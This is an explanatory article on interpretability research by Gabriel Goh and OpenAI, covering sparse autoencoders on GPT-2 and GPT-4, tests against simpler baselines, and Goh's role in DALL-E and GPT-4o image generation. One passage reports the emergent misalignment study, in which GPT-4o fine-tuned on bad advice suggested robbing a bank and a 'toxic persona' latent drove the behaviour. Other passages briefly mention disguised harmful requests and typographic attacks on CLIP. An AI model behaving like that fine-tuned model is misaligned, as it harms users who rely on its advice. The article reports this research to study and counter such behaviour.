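Radford, who had advised Goh on the CLIP study, suggested including a floor, meaning an amount of error that remains however many latents are added. The floor surprised the group, because an autoencoder with unlimited latents could in principle have one for every possible vector and so make no error. Their best guess is that activations contain some noise with no structure to learn. When they trained autoencoders on random noise, adding latents reduced the error far more slowly than it did on GPT-2's activations.

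### How well the latents describe GPT-4

An autoencoder can have a low reconstruction error and still lose information that the language model needs, so the researchers replaced GPT-4's vectors with the reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. Its loss, the usual measure of prediction error, rose to that of a model trained with 10 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

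The same autoencoder scores 98.2 per cent on an older measure, which compares how much the model's loss rises when the vectors are replaced with the reconstruction and when they are replaced with zeros. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the normal loss is 2.0, and that zeros raise it to 12.0 and the reconstruction to 2.2. The reconstruction then avoids 98 per cent of the increase caused by zeros. But zeros raise the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well, and a rise of 0.2 can undo a great deal of training. The comparison with training compute is more informative, and it shows that the autoencoder misses a lot of what GPT-4 uses.

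The group also tested the latents themselves:

- **Known features.** For each of 61 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language, they looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer. TopK latents generally did better than ReLU latents, and both did better than individual entries of the residual stream.
- **Simple explanations.** They described each latent in GPT-2 small by the short word patterns that activate it. For TopK latents, these descriptions caught more than 1.5 times as many of the real activations as for ReLU latents, with slightly more false alarms.
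- **Effects on the output.** Removing one latent from GPT-2 small affected the equivalent of 10 to 14 per cent of the vocabulary, compared with 60 per cent for one entry of the residual stream.

The word patterns were partly a response to a flaw in the 2023 scoring method, which did too little to penalise explanations that were too broad. For example, one feature activated at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every use of "stop" still scored highly.

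Most of these tests are on GPT-2 small, and the evidence for GPT-4 is weaker. Some of GPT-4's latents are clearly meaningful. One responds to phrases about things being flawed, and others respond to the same concept in several languages. But the authors concede that a large share of activations, especially in GPT-4, are "not yet adequately monosemantic", so they don't reliably correspond to one meaning. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) adds that a full map of a leading model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features.

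### Comparisons with simpler methods

Since 2025, researchers have asked whether sparse autoencoders do useful jobs better than methods that need less compute. They mostly don't when the job is detecting a known property. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, one of Google's open models, including requests disguised by tricks absent from the detectors' training data. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations was almost perfect. A probe limited to a single autoencoder latent could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 latents could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new tricks.

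Even a linear probe on the whole reconstruction did worse than one on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information. After these and other disappointing results, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that this test was unfair because even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that generalise better. He argued that a better test would let people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a probe may rely on. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the probes were only one reason for the change of priorities, and that the size of the gap was still evidence against the autoencoders. Marks's objection is reasonable for the probes limited to a few latents, but it doesn't explain the information missing from the reconstruction.

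Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over simple baselines in probing, though they did not rule out other uses. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warn that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to practical usefulness. This matters for TopK because a large part of the case for it was better reconstruction at a given sparsity.

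Results on steering, which means changing a model's output by turning a latent up or down, have improved somewhat. On AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark, sparse autoencoders did worse than several simple methods. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) attributed this to how the original test chose latents. They matched latents to topics using labelled posts from Stack Exchange and set a separate steering strength for each latent. The autoencoders then did almost as well as LoRA, a form of additional training that takes little compute, but still did worse than asking the model to mention the topic. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting unfair, because these models are trained to follow instructions. However, their method needs labelled data, and a main attraction of sparse autoencoders is that they don't.

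### Do the latents match real features?

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an autoencoder against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while three newer designs, including BatchTopK, recovered almost none. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent. All four reconstructed the activations about equally well.

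This is some of the best evidence for Goh's suggestion, but the experiment gave TopK the correct value of k, which is unknown for GPT-4. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that in a different artificial test, TopK's recovery fell from 98.4 per cent with k = 20 to 23.4 per cent with k = 50.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These scored about as well as normal ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to what the model says. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found a model's real features. The results don't show that normal autoencoders find nothing, particularly since one of the partly random versions could still adjust its directions within limits. Smith and colleagues criticize sparse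 autoencoders but still think they find far more structure than chance would produce.

The same problem affects the recent revival of k-SVD. Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders partly because k-SVD seemed too slow for language models. Stanford AI Lab describes a version that runs about 10,000 times faster than a simple implementation, cutting the running time from an estimated 30 days to eight minutes. It was competitive with sparse autoencoders on all six measures of a standard benchmark.

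So speed is no longer a decisive reason to prefer autoencoders, at least at the sizes tested. Their defenders also argue that k-SVD may be too powerful. Its search could find directions that the language model itself can't read, which a simple one-step encoder is less likely to do. The benchmark results don't show whether this happens.

### OpenAI's later work

Sparse autoencoders have worked better when researchers don't know in advance what they are looking for. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used one to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers starts behaving badly in general. They trained GPT-4o further on, for example, incorrect car maintenance advice. When asked for quick ways to make money, one of the resulting models suggested robbing a bank.

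The researchers used an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents for GPT-4o. They picked out the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most after the additional training, then turned each one up in the original model. Ten of them had a strong effect on misalignment. Turning up the strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" latent, made the original model misbehave, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better.

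This is a success for the method, because nobody had to guess beforehand that a persona was involved. But it isn't a full explanation because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, changing a model's behaviour through a direction doesn't prove that the model normally produces the behaviour that way.

Leo Gao, meanwhile, began looking for an alternative to sparse autoencoders. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) argue that explanations built on learned features may partly reflect the method that produced the features. They trained small language models in which as few as one in 1,000 weights is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections. On 20 simple programming tasks, the parts of the network needed for each task were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss. One circuit, which determines whether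 a piece of text closes with a single or double quotation mark, has only nine connections.

Such models are very inefficient, and the authors doubt that they will ever match the most capable ones. To study existing models, they therefore trained "bridges" that translate between an ordinary network and a sparse one. Each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder that uses a variant of TopK. Goh is not an author of this paper or of the one on emergent misalignment.

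## How does this research relate to Goh's work on image generators?

Goh worked on image generators and interpretability over the same years, and OpenAI used CLIP, the model whose neurons Goh studied, in several of its generators. It is harder to show that Goh's interpretability research changed how OpenAI built a generator. OpenAI doesn't mention such an influence in its launch posts, and neither does Goh in remarks quoted in the press coverage of GPT-4o's image generator.

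### DALL-E and its use of CLIP

OpenAI announced CLIP and DALL-E, its first system for turning text into pictures, on the same day in January 2021. Goh is the fifth of twelve authors on the CLIP paper and the third of eight on the DALL-E paper, whose first author is Aditya Ramesh. Alec Radford and Chelsea Voss worked with him on both the DALL-E paper and the multimodal neurons study.

DALL-E handles a picture much as a language model handles text. One network compresses a picture of 256 × 256 pixels into a grid of 32 × 32 tokens, each with 8,192 possible values. A second network, a transformer, learns to continue a caption with the 1,024 tokens of a matching picture. If c is the caption and t₁, t₂ and so on are the picture's tokens, the probability of a picture is

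p(t₁, …, t₁₀₂₄ | c) = p(t₁ | c) × p(t₂ | c, t₁) × … × p(t₁₀₂₄ | c, t₁, …, t₁₀₂₃).

The transformer generates an image by picking the tokens one at a time, and each choice depends on all the earlier ones. Models that work this way are called autoregressive.

Some of the resulting pictures were much better than others, so the team used CLIP to choose between them. DALL-E generated 512 pictures for a caption, CLIP scored how well each one matched it, and the team kept the best. The team used CLIP only to score the pictures, not to generate them.

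DALL-E 2 (2022) depended on CLIP much more heavily. Ramesh, Prafulla Dhariwal and colleagues trained one network to predict a CLIP image vector from a caption, and another to draw a picture from that vector. Goh is not an author of their paper, but it examines the typographic attacks that Goh's group had described a year earlier. In one example, CLIP classified a photograph of an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod. When DALL-E 2 drew new pictures from the photograph's CLIP vector, they showed apples. The vector evidently still contained information about the apple, even though CLIP had matched the photograph to the wrong caption.

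In this case the team did combine an interpretability finding with an image generator, but they did so to learn about CLIP rather than to improve the generator.

The DALL-E 2 team also suspected that CLIP caused two of the system's weaknesses. DALL-E 2 handled prompts such as "a red cube on top of a blue cube" worse than a comparable generator without CLIP vectors, and it struggled to write legible words. The team suggested that a CLIP vector may not record which property belongs to which object, or exactly how a word is spelled.

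### DALL-E 3

Goh had a leading part in the next version, DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released in September 2023. James Betker wrote at the time in a blog post, *DALL-E 3* (2023), that it had been a labour of love for "Aditya, Gabe and myself" for a little over a year. Goh also briefed journalists on the model, according to Platformer's *How to see the future using DALL-E 3*. In the accompanying paper, he is one of four authors whose names carry a star, which usually marks an equal contribution.

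*Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, by Betker, Goh and colleagues, addresses the problem that image generators often ignored words in a prompt or confused their meaning. The group hypothesized that this happened because the captions in the training data were noisy and inaccurate. A caption from the internet may name the main subject of a photograph and leave out everything around it.

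The group therefore trained a separate model to write long, detailed captions for the training images. They then trained DALL-E 3 on a mixture of 95 per cent generated captions and 5 per cent original ones. DALL-E 3 also worked best when given long descriptions, because it had been trained on them, so GPT-4 expanded users' short requests before passing them on.

The group still used CLIP, but now to prepare images for the captioning model. CLIP's image encoder compressed each image, since raw pixels would have been too much for the model to process. The group also used CLIP to score how well finished pictures matched their prompts.

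The paper offers one guess about what happens inside the generator, to explain why DALL-E 3 still left out letters or added extra ones. The group suspected that the problem lay in the part that reads the prompt. That part receives words as tokens, so the generator has to work out which letters a token stands for before it can draw them. The group left the question for future work.

### GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 with 4o image generation as ChatGPT's default image generator on 25 March 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) lists Goh under "Leadership" for image generation and as one of six people responsible for its foundational research. Other people led the product, engineering and inference work. Goh also helped present the launch video with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and four colleagues, as Kim (2025) notes in *4o Image Generation in ChatGPT and Sora*.

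The new generator is part of GPT-4o, the model that already answered ChatGPT users in text. ChatGPT previously passed image requests to DALL-E, a separate system. "We don't break up image generation and text generation," Goh said in a New York Times report that Aletihad republished as *OpenAI unveils new image generator that creates images from detailed, unusual instructions* (2025). A combined model can use what it has learned from text when it generates images, and Goh said it could handle requests such as a bicycle with triangular wheels.

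Goh gave the most technical account of GPT-4o's image generation to The Verge. Robison calls Goh the research lead in *OpenAI rolls out image generation powered by GPT-4o to ChatGPT*. Goh described the model as a "step change" and emphasised an improvement in binding, which means giving each object in a picture the right properties. If asked for a blue star and a red triangle, a generator with poor binding might draw a red star and no triangle.

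Goh told The Verge that most generators begin to mix up colours and shapes at about five to eight objects, while this one could manage 15 to 20. OpenAI's post puts the range at 10 to 20. The improvement may well be real, but neither source gives a success rate or describes a test. The post illustrates the claim with a grid of 16 objects, including a tie-dye "42" and a blue and white giraffe, but labels it the best of five attempts.

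In the same interview, Goh speculated that the better binding and text might come from a change in how the images are generated. DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 were diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine the whole picture at once. GPT-4o's generator is autoregressive and, according to Robison, produces a picture from left to right and top to bottom. Goh also stressed the persistence that text required, calling it "a process of iteration that took many, many months to get right". A typo in a small title can make a whole picture unusable, and very small text was still a weak point.

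Cybertechmag's *OpenAI's new image generator aims to be practical enough for designers* (2025), a repost of an MIT Technology Review article, quotes Goh calling the generator "a new tool for communication". In the same article, David Raskino of the video-generation company Irreverent Labs thought OpenAI had probably needed millions of images of text at different angles and orientations to improve the lettering.

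### The later ChatGPT Images releases

OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (16 December 2025) lists Goh first among the project leaders, as "Research Lead". The release made editing more precise, so a request to change one thing was more likely to leave the lighting, composition and people's faces unchanged. OpenAI also compared the old and new models on a grid of 36 items, more than twice as many as in March.

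Goh's position after that is less clear. OpenAI's April 2026 forum announcement for ChatGPT Images 2.0, *Livestream starting now* (2026), lists Goh first among six presenters joining Altman but gives no job titles. Press coverage called another presenter, Boyuan Chen, a research lead, while an unsigned web page, *GPT Image 2 Team Revealed*, calls Goh the team lead. Both could be true, since a project can have several leads, but an unsigned page is poor evidence of someone's title or of how the team divided the work.

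According to Shapiro's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Launch*, Goh said during the livestream that people who have seen enough of the new model's pictures start to notice flaws in older ones.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), published in September, doesn't list contributors, so it doesn't show whether Goh had a role. OpenAI released another version in November, and *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people make 4 billion pictures a week with the company's image tools. The December 2025 credit is still the strongest evidence of Goh's position.

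### Two lines of work at once

The dates rule out a simple story in which Goh gave up interpretability to build products.

| Date | Interpretability | Image generation |
|---|---|---|
| February–March 2021 | Leads the study of multimodal neurons | Co-author of the first DALL-E paper |
| May 2023 | Co-author of the work using GPT-4 to explain neurons | At work on DALL-E 3 |
| September 2023 | | DALL-E 3 announced |
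| June 2024 | Co-author of the sparse autoencoder paper | |
| March 2025 | | Leads image generation in GPT-4o |
| December 2025 | | Research lead for the new ChatGPT Images |

Work on DALL-E 3 began around the summer of 2022, judging by Betker's "little over a year", so the 2023 paper on explaining neurons appeared during that work. The autoencoder paper came out after DALL-E 3, and a month after OpenAI first promised image generation in GPT-4o.

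However, the table shows little about how Goh divided the time. Suggesting TopK for the autoencoders, for example, could have taken far less time than running the experiments. *GPT Image 2 Team Revealed* describes a gradual change of direction that began with DALL-E. This is consistent with the table, in which Goh led the 2021 interpretability study but had smaller roles in the 2023 and 2024 studies.

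### Did interpretability change the generators?

CLIP is a documented connection between the two lines of work, at least up to 2023, since OpenAI used it in some way for all three versions of DALL-E. But a team can use CLIP as a component without using anything Goh's group discovered about its neurons. OpenAI's posts about GPT-4o's image generator and the later ChatGPT Images releases don't mention CLIP.

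A design decision based on what someone had seen inside a network would be a stronger connection. For example, a team might find a feature that mixes up the colours of neighbouring objects and change the training to prevent it. OpenAI and Goh have given other kinds of explanation. The reason for DALL-E 3's captions was a hypothesis about noisy data. For GPT-4o, OpenAI credits training on images and text together, followed by "aggressive post-training", while Goh pointed to the autoregressive design and months of small improvements.

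People could discover the binding problem from the generated pictures, without looking inside a network. When OpenAI announced the first DALL-E, it reported that the model confused the colours of objects as a caption listed more of them.

OpenAI suggested in 2021 that interpretability could be used for safety, so it might also have affected the image generators' safeguards. The safeguards in OpenAI's March 2025 post include metadata that marks pictures as generated, blocks on prohibited content, and a reasoning model that checks prompts and pictures against written policies. For Images 2.5, OpenAI lists checks on prompts and images, metadata, and invisible watermarks. All of these act on the generator's inputs or outputs, and none involves examining its internal features.

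The lack of any mention is only weak evidence that this research had no influence. Launch posts aim to present a product, journalists had little reason to ask about neurons, and OpenAI has published few details of how its recent generators work. Goh's experience with CLIP may have shaped many small decisions that nobody recorded.

Similarities between the two lines of work don't show that one led to the other. CLIP can read words in a picture and GPT-4o can write them, but DALL-E 2, the generator that relied most directly on CLIP's vectors, rendered text badly, and its makers thought those vectors might be the reason. In a 2016 essay, Goh changed faces by adding atoms to a vector, and ChatGPT now changes them on request, but OpenAI doesn't say that its model edits pictures in that way. Goh's earlier work on image generation offers a much closer precedent for GPT-4o's autoregressive design,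 since the first DALL-E also drew its pictures one token at a time.
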